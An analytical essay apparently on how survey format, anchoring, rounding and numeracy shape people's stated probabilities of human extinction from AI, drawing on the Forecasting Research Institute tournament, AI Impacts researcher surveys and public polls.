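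The order of the questions may also have mattered, since everyone gave a percentage first and filled in X later. Some people may have taken the second request, with its list of rare events, as a hint that their first answer had been too high. Others may have thought harder the second time. Asking half of a new sample for one in X first would show how much of the fall was due to the order.

Karger described one follow-up that comes close to testing the examples. The institute asked members of the public again but cut the rarest events from the list, and several respondents then chose the lowest probability that was left. He gave no figures, so we don't know how many people did this or what happened to the median. If a fifth of the sample did, the other four fifths may have had stable beliefs. But anyone who chooses the rarest event on the list, whatever it is, is not reporting a belief about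 a particular number. Gurmankin and colleagues suspected the same problem with the magnifier, because people may take its enlarged low end as a sign that a small answer is expected.

In the original survey, however, both medians were below 1 in 10 million, so the median respondent did not just copy one of these examples. Most people thought human extinction less likely than a random baby growing up to be president, but they may still have used the presidency as a starting point and raised X a little.

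### Three ways to read the two answers

The graduates may have believed all along that extinction was extremely unlikely, and the percentage question may have inflated their answers. The excess fifties would not explain this inflation, because a minority of high answers barely affects a median. Rounding to whole percentages would not fully explain it either, because someone who believes the chance is 1 in 30 million might round up to 1%, but the median was 2%.

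Compression toward 50% could explain more of the gap. With the slope of 0.34 that Enke and Graeber found for people who were 50% unsure of their answers, a belief of 1 in 30 million becomes a stated 0.3%, still well short of 2%. An answer of 2% would imply a belief of about 1 in 94,000 with that slope, or about 1 in 1,200 with the slope of 0.55 for people who reported no doubt. These rough guesses suggest that the percentages may have been far too high and the one-in-X answers far too low.

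On the opposite reading, the graduates really believed something like 2%, and the rare examples anchored their later answers. Lightning deaths and presidential births are not evidence about AI, but using them as examples suggests that the researcher has numbers in the hundreds of thousands or millions in mind.

The one-in-X medians are hard to defend as considered beliefs. Suppose a graduate knows that the median expert in the tournament said 3%, and thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that this is right. Her own probability should then be at least 0.0001 × 3%, or about 1 in 330,000, which is 90 times the median answer of 1 in 30 million. To believe the lower figure, she would have to be almost completely sure that the experts were wrong. The AI sceptics in the institute's later project had spent dozens of hours on the arguments and still said 0.1%, which is 30,000 times the graduates' figure.

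A third possibility is that the graduates had no particular probability in mind. They may have thought only that extinction was very unlikely, and picked a number that sounded that way in each format. As a percentage, 2% or 5% would sound very unlikely, but after a list that runs to 1 in 10 million, it would take something in the millions. "One in a million" is also a common phrase for a rare event, and people may use it as loosely as they use "fifty-fifty".

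Karger raised a similar possibility about the people who chose the lowest number left on the list. They might be very poorly calibrated, he said, or they might just be trying to tell the researcher that the risk is very low. He was not sure how to update on their answers.

The three readings predict different results in experiments that someone could run.

| Experiment | Percentages inflated | One-in-X answers anchored | Both mean "very unlikely" |
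|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the rarest examples and ask for one in X | Answers hardly change | Answers rise | Many people choose the new lowest example |
| Ask about events with known rates, some rare and some common | One in X is closer to the truth for rare events and no worse for common ones | One in X is too low for common events as well | Events at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million get similar answers |
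| Ask which is likelier, extinction from AI by 2100 or drawing the one red ball from 1,000 | Most people choose the ball | Most people choose extinction | Choices stay much the same with 100 balls or a million |

The experiment with the balls is useful because nobody has to state a probability. A person who thinks the chance of extinction is 2% should choose extinction as more likely than drawing the one red ball from 1,000, and a person who thinks it is 1 in 30 million should choose the ball. Varying the number of balls would show roughly where each person switches, if they switch at all.

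For now, the third reading seems the most likely for most of the graduates. It explains why some people follow the bottom of the list, and why the graduates kept AI at about half of the total risk even though that total changed so much. It also fits the results from the forensic clinicians, who judged patients dangerous equally often on scales that gave very different probabilities. But different readings can be true of different people. A graduate who had followed the debate about AI may have believed 2% and then been swayed by the examples, while someone who had never thought about it may have had no number in mind either time.

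If the third reading is right, averaging the two medians would not help. The geometric mean of 2% and 1 in 30 million is about 1 in 39,000, but this would only be the midpoint between two numbers used to mean "very unlikely", and a different list of examples would have given a different midpoint.

### Whether experts' answers would fall too

The reader who pointed out the survey result under the announcement called it "incredibly strong evidence of anchoring bias" and thought the bias worked in both directions, since people who see percentages look for an answer between 1 and 99. The reader also asked whether the high estimates from experts and superforecasters might result from how the question was asked. People often cite the median expert as a reason to take extinction from AI seriously, and the reader wondered whether that expert would have said 1 in 50,000 if asked for odds.

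An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the institute had not spent much time on this framing effect when it designed the tournament, and that the size of the effect had surprised everyone. The employee thought it had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already held considered views, so the framing would influence their answers less, and because superforecasters should be more fluent in probabilities than educated members of the public.

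The reader agreed but said that "less" than six orders of magnitude could still be a great deal. If the superforecasters' answers fell by three orders and the experts' by four, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' median of 3% would become about 1 in 330,000. Experts would then appear slightly less worried than superforecasters, and the tournament's best-known finding would disappear. The reader made up these reductions as an illustration, and nothing suggests that they are realistic. But they show that the format could affect the gap between the groups, as well as the level of their answers, if one group is more sensitive to it.

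The forecasters' answers give the employee some support. The superforecasters' median chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens, so the percentage format did not stop them from going far below 1%. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* analyses 163 of the tournament's forecasts for AI, converted into a risk per year. Leaving out zeros, the lowest twentieth were at or below 0.0000012% a year, or about 1 in a million by 2100, and the highest twentieth were at or above 0.59% a year, or about 37% by 2100. Some participants therefore gave tiny numbers without seeing any examples, while others gave very large numbers even though they could have given tiny ones.

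A person with a settled view can also give a high answer in the one-in-X format. In his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at 1 in 10. (His definition includes disasters that ruin humanity's future without killing everyone.) Karger recalled experts in the tournament who based their forecasts on Ord's book, and those experts seem very unlikely to change their answer to 1 in a million after reading about lightning. If their forecasts are wrong, the error would come from Ord's estimates, and a better question would not correct it.

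Evidence from other fields is less reassuring. Changing the response options halved the forensic clinicians' average probability, despite their experience. However, the scale no longer affected the answers of Gurmankin's students once they had figures for the risks. AI experts have experience, like the clinicians, and figures to refer to, like the informed students, but those figures are other people's guesses.

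Experts' answers would probably fall by much less than the public's. But even a tenfold fall would exceed the gap between the experts and the superforecasters, so the question matters even if the employee is right. When Karger spoke to Rodriguez, in an interview published in September 2024, the institute had not yet asked either group the one-in-X question.

### Testing questions on events with known rates

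The institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better ways to elicit low-probability forecasts as one of five topics for further research. When Rodriguez interviewed Karger, Pavel Atanasov, a researcher who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment to test ways of asking for low and mid-range probabilities of events with known rates.

Karger said some methods were already doing better than others, but did not say which. The team had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people, so he did not know whether the result would hold up. He expected reference events to help, because most people rarely deal with chances like 1 in 10,000 and have no feel for them, but he wanted to test whether the events instead anchor people to worse answers.

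It is unclear whether the institute has since published a comparison of percentages and one in X. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a 2025 study of low-probability events by Atanasov and colleagues, but the result it reports is about how to reward forecasters. Atanasov and colleagues compared unpaid forecasts with forecasts rewarded by the Brier score or by a proxy score, which compares a forecast with a combination of other people's forecasts, such as their average. Forecasts rewarded by the proxy score were significantly more accurate than unpaid forecasts and about as accurate as those rewarded by the Brier score.

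This is encouraging for questions about 2100, because researchers can calculate a proxy score without waiting for the outcome. But a proxy score can't correct an error that everyone shares. If a question leads the whole group to say 2%, a forecaster who believes 1 in 30 million will get the best score by saying 2% too. If the score uses squared differences, it also rewards precision near zero as little as the Brier score does.

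Researchers could also test formats that don't require a list of rare events. They might ask people to choose an order of magnitude first, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then to narrow it down. The list of ranges would still have to end somewhere, and some people would probably choose the last one. Researchers might also show people what their answers imply. Someone who gives engineered and natural pandemics together a 1% chance of causing extinction, and natural pandemics alone 0.8%, could be asked whether they think natural pandemics make up four fifths of the danger.

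Rodriguez objected that a question format that clearly works best for events with known rates might still fail for extinction. Karger agreed that the step from events with a base rate to events without one is hard to understand. But he also saw a similarity between lightning and AI, since Rodriguez hadn't known the risk from lightning either until he told her. He proposed moving from one kind of event to the other in stages, for example by asking for the chance that lightning will kill a random person in 50 years' time. The current rate still matters for that question, but forecasters also have to consider how technology might change it.

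The stages may not extend to AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that we can estimate fairly well how often an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the earth, but we can't reliably estimate whether humanity could deflect it. For AI, we lack even an equivalent of the impact rate. A trend fitted to the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current systems, and the people who say 3% are worried about systems nobody has built yet.

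## Signs of these errors in surveys about AI catastrophe

Researchers who survey AI experts usually ask them to type a percentage and seldom check what the experts mean by it. People in the Dutch experiment gave the most focal responses in that format, so we should expect answers to cluster at round numbers in the AI surveys too. Excess answers of 50% should pull the mean above the median, and small changes in wording may change both. Much of this appears in the published results, but a wide gap between mean and median can also come from real disagreement.

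### Three wordings of one question

The longest series of these surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in its *FAQ* that she ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, contacted people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. They offered $50 and described the subject only vaguely, so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to reply. About 15% of those they reached, or 2,778 people, took part.

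Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents typed their answers.

| Cause named in the question | Year | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 5% |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
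| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 10% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Extinction through losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median answer to the narrower question was higher in both years. After the first round, Grace (2022) suggested that this might be because different people got the two questions and the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%. That was reasonable with about 150 people in each group, but it is less convincing now that the difference has recurred in much larger groups. The two means in 2023 are 3.2 percentage points apart, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference. Chance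 alone would produce such a gap less than once in 100 surveys.

The wording more likely explains the doubled median. The phrase "human inability to control" specifies how the disaster would happen, and people may find an event easier to believe once they can picture its cause. Some people in the numeracy training study similarly rated a theft with a break-in as more likely than a theft of any kind. Each AI researcher saw only one question, so none contradicted themselves. The doubling is also much smaller than the difference between the college graduates' answers in percentages and their answers as "one in X".

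The 100-year limit lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. In the youth survey, answers about death that hardly changed with the length of time were a sign of error. So small a change is easier to defend here, because the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and someone who fears such machines may well expect the danger to come within a century.

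Answers to other questions in the survey give direct evidence of mistakes. 196 people, or 7% of the sample, said that an AI milestone was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. A few gave numbers that added up to 100%, so they had probably divided the probability between periods. Grace and colleagues also asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half as much funding, research effort or other inputs. They saw far more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that people had misunderstood the question. If someone misread an extinction question, it would be harder to notice, because each respondent types only one number.

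Despite their training in AI, the researchers also gave different forecasts depending on how Grace and colleagues asked about dates. When they gave the probability of human-level machines by certain years, their combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years. When they gave the years by which certain probabilities would be reached, it reached 50% after 17 years.

### Round answers and a median that doubles

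The median answer to the extinction questions has been either 5% or 10% every time, probably because few people answer 6%, 7%, 8% or 9%. The median then stays at 5% while opinion shifts, and jumps to 10% once half of the sample answers 10% or more.

The published spreads also suggest that people gave round answers. The interquartile range (the gap between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranking) is 19 points for the general question about AI advances. The lower answer can't be above the median of 5%, so the most natural pair is 1% and 20%. For the question about control, a range of 29 points suggests 1% and 30%, and for the 100-year question, a range of 19.9 points suggests 0.1% and 20%. If so, at least a quarter of the people who got the 100-year question answered 0.1% or less, without a list of rare events to prompt them. Some of the others may have rounded up,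 but the format clearly allowed researchers to give small probabilities.

Data cleaning may have raised some low answers slightly. Grace and colleagues changed "<20" to 20, for example, and by the same rule an answer of "<1" would become 1%, even if the person meant one in a million. Too few people probably answered this way to affect the results much.

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, about 10% of the people invited replied, and the analysis covered 1,580 of them. The median answer to the general question had doubled from 5% to 10%, so a newspaper could truthfully report that the typical researcher's estimate had doubled in a year, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

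Changing fewer than one in ten answers from 5% to 10% would have doubled the 2023 median for each extinction question, because at least 41% of the people who got each question had already answered 10% or more. That change would have raised the mean by less than half a percentage point. The mean actually rose by more, so opinion may well have moved, but the doubled median exaggerates how far.

Across all three wordings in the fourth survey, 1,489 people gave a mean answer of 18.2%, with 51% saying at least 10% and 26% saying at least 25%. Portfolio also reports that 43% of researchers thought an AI-caused catastrophe warranted substantial or extreme concern. These results are roughly consistent, which is some evidence that many researchers who say 10% don't use it to mean "hardly worth worrying about". We would need each person's answers to both questions to be sure. The sample probably includes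 too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list.

### How fifties move the mean and the median

If 85% of respondents say 1% and the other 15% say 50%, the mean is 8.35% (0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 50%) and the median is 1%. The 50% answers make the mean more than eight times as large but don't change the median, which is why researchers often trust the median more.

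The median is unaffected in this example only because everyone else gives the same answer. In practice, other people's answers vary, as they do in this made-up sample of 100.

| Answer | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 20 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 15 |

The mean is 12% and the median is 5%. Without the answers of 50%, the mean of the remaining 85 answers is 5.3% and the median is 1%, so the median falls by a factor of five and the mean by a little more than two. The median depends on how many answers of 50% there are, and when answers cluster on a few values, a small shift in rank can change the median a lot.

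The same figures could come from people who believe the risk is high. If the 15% in the first example gave answers that ranged from 20% to 80% and averaged 50%, and none of them said "fifty", the mean would still be 8.35% and the median 1%.

Some well-informed people who say "fifty" mean it as an estimate. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about half and compares it to a coin toss. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a meeting for leaders in existential risk gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Their estimates may be badly wrong, but it is hard to believe that many of them had no view.

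The main results of the 2023 survey don't include the number of people who answered exactly 50%, but we can work out an upper limit. The median for the general question was 5% and the interquartile range was 19 points, so the upper quartile was at most 24%, and no more than a quarter of respondents gave a higher answer. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the individual answers and found that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. About 5% of respondents therefore said 70% or more, which leaves at most about 20% who could have said 50%.

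Suppose that the full 20% said 50% and all of them meant "I don't know". The mean of the remaining answers would be (16.2 − 0.2 × 50) / 0.8, or about 7.8%. The median would fall to somewhere between 5% and the answer a quarter of the way up the ranking, which was probably 1%. Fifties could therefore account for up to about half of the mean, but they can't explain why researchers as a group gave more than a tiny fraction of a percent. The real effect is probably smaller, since the calculation assumes the largest possible number of fifties and that none were sincere.

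Kauk notes that the survey's data are available in a public archive, so a researcher could spend an afternoon replacing these limits with an actual count of the answers at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The count would show how many people gave each answer, but not what they meant by it.

Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher numbers. This suggests that lack of knowledge is not the main source of high answers. If it were, we would expect them to give lower numbers. However, people who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject, so this result can't show that thinking about it makes estimates more accurate.

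### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

Almost everyone in the 2023 survey also answered a question that made it harder to say "fifty-fifty". They had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst outcome got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. In the general question, the median was also 5%, but the mean was 16.2%.

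If anything, the 9% should have been the higher figure, because outcomes can be extremely bad without human extinction and respondents had to assume that the powerful machines would exist. One possible explanation is that people with no idea divide the probability equally among the options, which would give extinction 20% here instead of 50%. This would lower the mean a good deal and might leave the median unchanged.

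Even so, equal division can't explain the whole difference. Moving from 50% to 20% lowers a person's answer by 30 points, so 24% of the sample would have had to do this to lower the mean by 7.2 points, but at most 20% could have said 50% to the general question. Perhaps having to assign a probability to good outcomes also reminded people that they expected some.

Answers to the two questions also followed different trends. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for the worst of the five outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the general question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. Someone who cited only the first change could claim that researchers had become much less worried, though the answers to the general question don't support this.

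Grace published some counts from the 2022 round for the five-outcome question. A quarter of respondents gave the worst outcome 0%, and 48% gave it at least 10%, so opinions differed widely on both sides of the 5% median. Grace (2023) later compared the full set of individual answers with those from 2016. The most notable change was a new group of people at the very pessimistic end, although the median was 5% in both years. Researchers who report only the median to avoid the influence of fifty-fifty answers can therefore miss a growing minority who think disaster very likely.

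### A coin-flip option at Harvard

The median was far higher in a March 2026 survey of people attending a book talk at Harvard University. The speaker, Nate Soares, had co-written the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 89 people answered a version of the general question both before and after the talk. Before it, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, and their mean was 50.5%.

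Kestin and Soares asked a different question from AI Impacts. They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which makes disaster more likely for anyone who expects governments to step in. They also had people choose from seven options instead of typing a number. Only one option was below 5%, and the middle one was labelled "40–60% (roughly a coin flip)". That label makes the middle option an obvious choice for people who have no idea and would say "fifty-fifty". People who simply wanted to say "medium" would choose it too, as people apparently did when they judged patients' risk of violence.

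The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys with the same wording, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed. This comparison doesn't depend on the seven options, so it is good evidence that worried people were more likely to attend. But we can't infer from it what percentages the audience would have typed.

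We therefore can't tell how much of the gap between this audience's median and the researchers' 5% comes from the audience and how much comes from the scale. Everyone in the room used the same options, and nobody has given those options to a random sample of AI researchers. Because people answered on their own devices, the organisers could easily have measured the scale's effect on this audience by showing half of them the seven options and asking the other half to type a number.

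The mean of 50.5% also doesn't indicate how many people said "fifty" because they had no idea, since adding or removing such answers would hardly change it. Confidence was moderate, averaging 2.72 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only 17% of the audience were very or completely confident in their answer.

The second survey provides a weak test of whether people chose the middle, coin-flip option to mean "I don't know". After the event, 29 people chose a higher option than before and six a lower one. Among the 15 who had known little about the subject, 60% moved up, and their confidence also rose more than other people's. We would expect this if some of them had started without a view. But people's first answers did not significantly predict who moved, as they should have if the middle option had mainly meant "I don't know", because those who chose it would have been especially likely to move.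 With only 35 changes, the survey could easily have missed such a pattern. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard.

### Giving 50% a label

Respondents who have no confidence in their forecasts need a way to say so. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about whether AI systems will ever have experiences such as seeing or feeling pain. They also asked how confident respondents were in their forecasts. Fifty percent on the confidence scale meant "somewhat confident", so a person with no confidence could choose a much lower number. On the AI Impacts question, a person can't use 0% to express a lack of confidence, because there it means that extinction is impossible.

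Labelling 50% as "somewhat confident" solves the problem only for questions about confidence. It would be a poor label for the probability of an event, since someone who thinks the odds are even is no more confident that it will happen than that it won't. A survey about extinction could ask first for the probability and then, on the labelled scale, for the respondent's confidence in it. Researchers could then see whether people who said "fifty" were less confident than the rest.

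The forecasts in this survey show the same gap between mean and median as the extinction answers. When asked in 2024 for the chance that AI systems already had subjective experience, the AI researchers gave a median of 1% and a mean of 12.5%, while the public gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.3%. Fear of catastrophe is unlikely to be the cause, because AI systems having subjective experience isn't a disaster in itself. The gap could come from a minority who believed that the systems had experiences, or from a minority who typed 50 because they had no idea.

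Averages near 50% can also be mistaken for uncertainty when they mostly reflect disagreement. When both groups were asked how likely it was that we could tell whether an AI system had subjective experience, their means were 57% and 55%, which Dreksler and colleagues took as a sign that both groups were unsure. But the standard deviations were about 28 and 31 points, and answers spread evenly from 0% to 100% would have a standard deviation of 29, so many people gave answers far from 50%.

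### Percentages from the public

Some of the most useful counts of public responses come from a small online survey in July 2018, which asked about human extinction from any cause. Participants recruited on Mechanical Turk typed a percentage for each of three periods. The analysis excluded anyone who entered a number above 100, which left 395 Americans.

| | Next 50 years | Next 100 years | Next 500 years |
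|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Mean | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| Share who said 0% | 34% | 20% | 7% |
| Share who gave a number between 0% and 1% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Share who said 1% | 19% | 12% | 9% |
| Share who said 50% or more | 6% | 13% | 30% |

For the next 50 years, more than half of the sample answered either 0% or 1%, and only 5% gave a number between the two. Many of those people must have rounded, unless hardly anyone believes the chance is something like one in 1,000. Excluding answers above 100 removes impossible probabilities, but it doesn't catch a person who means 0.1% and types 10, because a misplaced decimal point near the bottom of the scale almost always produces a valid percentage.

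The 100-year answers had a median of 5%, a mean of 16% and a standard deviation of 23 points. The AI researchers' answers to the general question in 2023 had the same median and standard deviation, and a mean of 16.2%. The first group was judging extinction from any cause within a century, and the second was judging extinction or disempowerment from AI with no time limit. The match may be a coincidence, or it may be that people who think an event is unlikely but possible tend to produce this pattern of many small round numbers and a minority of very high ones, whatever the subject. In that case, the researchers' 5% would be weaker evidence about AI than it seems.

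The 2018 participants also rated their confidence, with a median of 80 out of 100 for the 50-year question. Yet 49 of them remarked, unprompted, that they rarely or never thought about human extinction. They may have been confident that extinction was very unlikely and typed 1% because it seemed close to the bottom of the scale. Someone with good reasons to prefer 1% to 0.01% could give the same confidence rating, so the rating is a less precise check than asking directly what the number means.

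The response options may have raised the answers in an earlier survey. In 2013, Randle and Eckersley asked 2,073 people in four English-speaking countries about extinction within 100 years and offered no option below 1%. Of these people, 24% chose 50% or more, compared with 13% of the people who typed a percentage in 2018. The samples also differed, so the response options may explain only part of the gap.

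Recent polls about AI have produced much more alarming headlines, but the prominent ones have people answer in words instead of percentages. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of the 1,770 American adults YouGov surveyed for Yahoo News in October 2025 said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Taken literally, "likely" means a chance above 50%, whereas the college graduates in the XPT's public survey gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. Part of the difference probably comes from the answer format, though opinion may also have changed a great deal since 2022, and the YouGov question, as reported, had no deadline.

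The research firm Public First used other categories in a poll for Politico in September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% of 2,064 American adults said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The three groups add up to a headline figure of 63%. But a person who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% could reasonably call that a significant risk, because so many lives are at stake, while another person might call a 30% chance moderate. The 63% could therefore include people whose estimates differ by a factor of 30 or more, and some who chose "significant" could have lower estimates than some who chose "moderate".

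A pollster could keep these categories, which most people find easy to use, and also ask a random part of the sample for a percentage. The follow-up question from the 2012 Dutch survey would then show how many of the 50% answers to take literally.

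## How much of the disagreement about AI catastrophe comes from numeracy

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Trouble with percentages can't plausibly explain that gap. But among the thousands of people who answer surveys, some of the spread in estimates must come from errors in turning beliefs into numbers.

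To say how much, we need a measure of spread. Taking the base-10 logarithm of each stated probability makes one unit equal to one order of magnitude. The variance is then the average squared distance from the mean. If s is the logarithm of what a person states, b the logarithm of what they believe, and e the response error (s − b), then:

Var(s) = Var(b) + Var(e) + 2 Cov(b, e)

The last term, the covariance, is negative if people with low beliefs tend to overstate them and people with high beliefs tend to understate them, as they do under compression. The table shows how different errors change the spread when beliefs have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude.

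| Type of error | Var(b) | Var(e) | 2 Cov(b, e) | Var(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone overstates by a factor of ten | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Random errors of about half an order of magnitude | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Everyone compresses equally, with g at 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 | −0.8 | 0.36 |

In the first row, everyone's answer is badly wrong, but the spread is the same as if they had all reported their beliefs accurately. Multiplying every answer by ten adds 1 to every logarithm, which raises the mean but leaves the differences between people unchanged. The college graduates' fall from 2% to 1 in 30 million therefore does little to explain why graduates disagree with each other. In the third row, response error removes almost two thirds of the variance in belief from the answers (the figures are approximate and apply to small probabilities), so better questions could make people appear to disagree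 more. Compression adds to the spread only when some people compress more than others.

If the way a survey asks a question raises or lowers the answers overall, that shift adds to the apparent disagreement when somebody compares surveys that asked in different ways. For example, the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed and the AI researchers answered differently worded questions on different scales, more than two years apart. Anyone who pooled the two samples would count the effects of these differences as disagreement.

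Language models give very similar answers to the same question. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers, and the middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a factor of less than five. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed the estimates. This agreement does not show that people would also agree if they were better at arithmetic, because the developers trained these models on much of the same text, which leaves fewer differences between them. An error common to all the models would also not show up in the spread.

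Answers of 0% are a problem for any analysis that uses the logarithms of stated probabilities, because zero has no logarithm. Researchers have to drop these answers or replace them with a small number, and using one in a quadrillion produces far more variance than using one in 10,000. They should at least report their choice alongside the result.

### What a correlation with numeracy would mean

If anyone has tested people's numeracy and also asked them for the odds of an AI catastrophe, the result is not widely known. We can still work out what such a result would mean.

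Suppose the correlation between numeracy and the logarithm of stated risk were −0.3. Numeracy would then account for only 9% of the variance (the square of the correlation), but it could still affect any one answer considerably. If the answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, a person one standard deviation below average in numeracy would on average state a risk 0.45 orders of magnitude higher than a person of average numeracy, which is a factor of 2.8.

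A correlation of −0.3 is a reasonable guess for the public. If the two groups in *Too Worried to Judge* were equal in size, the gap between their ratings of breast cancer risk corresponds to a correlation of about −0.32, which is 10% of the variance explained. The correlation could be quite different for percentages about AI.

An imprecise test makes the effect look smaller than it is. *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples* (Ghazal, Cokely and Garcia-Retamero, 2014) reports that scores on the Berlin test and the three-question Schwartz test correlate at only about 0.5. If both tests measured the same skill equally well and their errors were unrelated, half of the variance in each score would be noise. We would then divide the observed −0.3 by the square root of 0.5, which gives −0.42, and numeracy would account for 18% of the variance instead of 9%. This correction is probably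 too large. The Berlin test is much harder than the Schwartz test, so the two may correlate weakly partly because they measure somewhat different skills.

The 9% could also be too high, because it would include the effects of schooling, knowledge of AI and anything else correlated with numeracy, unless the researchers measured these too. Some of the 9% could also be real disagreement, if low numeracy led people to false beliefs about the risk.

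Numeracy also differs from response error. A professor of statistics who says "fifty" because she has no idea adds to the response error, but her numeracy score doesn't show this. Numeracy scores don't show cognitive uncertainty either, which Enke and Graeber found largely unrelated to education. Response error could therefore be large in a group where numeracy explains almost none of the disagreement.

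### Numeracy among highly educated people

Ghazal and colleagues tested 5,408 Dutch people. Most followed a link in a newspaper article about statistics, and the rest took part in a national numeracy survey. Half of the newspaper group had more than one degree, and 61% got every question right on a short version of the Berlin test, compared with 38% of the survey group. The differences between occupations were fairly small. Statisticians and mathematicians averaged 92% of the maximum score, people in computing and engineering 87%, and people in customer services 74%. The participants were volunteers who wanted to test themselves, so these averages are surely higher than those of their professions.

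In one task, participants judged how helpful a drug was after reading that 80 of 800 people who didn't take it died of a heart attack, compared with 16 of 100 who did. The death rate was higher with the drug (16% compared with 10%), but the drug looks helpful if you compare only the number of deaths. About a quarter of the newspaper group got this wrong. Scores on the Berlin test accounted for 4% of the variance in accuracy on this task and 7% of the variance in how well people chose between sums of money. So even among people who are good with numbers, differences in numeracy explain some of the variation in performance, but only a little.

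Part of the benefit of numeracy seems to come from knowing when to doubt oneself. On the drug task, 27% of those with the lowest numeracy scores were overconfident, compared with 8% of those with the highest. Nearly everyone in the sample could do the sums, so Ghazal and colleagues think the more numerate did better largely because they deliberated more and judged their own accuracy better.

AI researchers would probably score about as well as the engineers, and with scores that similar, numeracy as these tests measure it can't explain much of their disagreement. But none of the tasks tested whether people can tell one in 1,000 from one in 100,000. British cancer specialists did well with percentages but struggled with 0.0005, and training neural networks gives people no more practice in judging how often rare disasters happen. Superforecasters have had far more practice with probabilities,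 but mostly on geopolitical questions whose scoring hardly distinguishes 1% from 0.01%. A test of very small probabilities might reveal differences among experts that the existing tests miss.

### Eight weeks of argument

Much of the best evidence about skilled forecasters comes from a project that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. Most of the worried participants were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the field. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff had recommended many of the worried participants. Participants argued on an online forum and met opponents one-on-one by video every two weeks, when each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic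 spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

The researchers picked people who disagreed, so the size of the gap between the two groups doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their numbers credited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI, so the debate itself probably accounts for only part of the convergence.

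If misplaced decimal points had caused the gap, 80 hours of explaining one's number to an opponent should have exposed them. Compression is harder to rule out this way, because a person can defend an inflated number for months without noticing that it is inflated. But the compression would have to be extreme. For the worried group's 25% to be a compressed version of the sceptics' 0.1%, with an anchor of 50%, g would have to be about 0.16, less than half of what Enke and Graeber found even among people who were 50% unsure of their answers.

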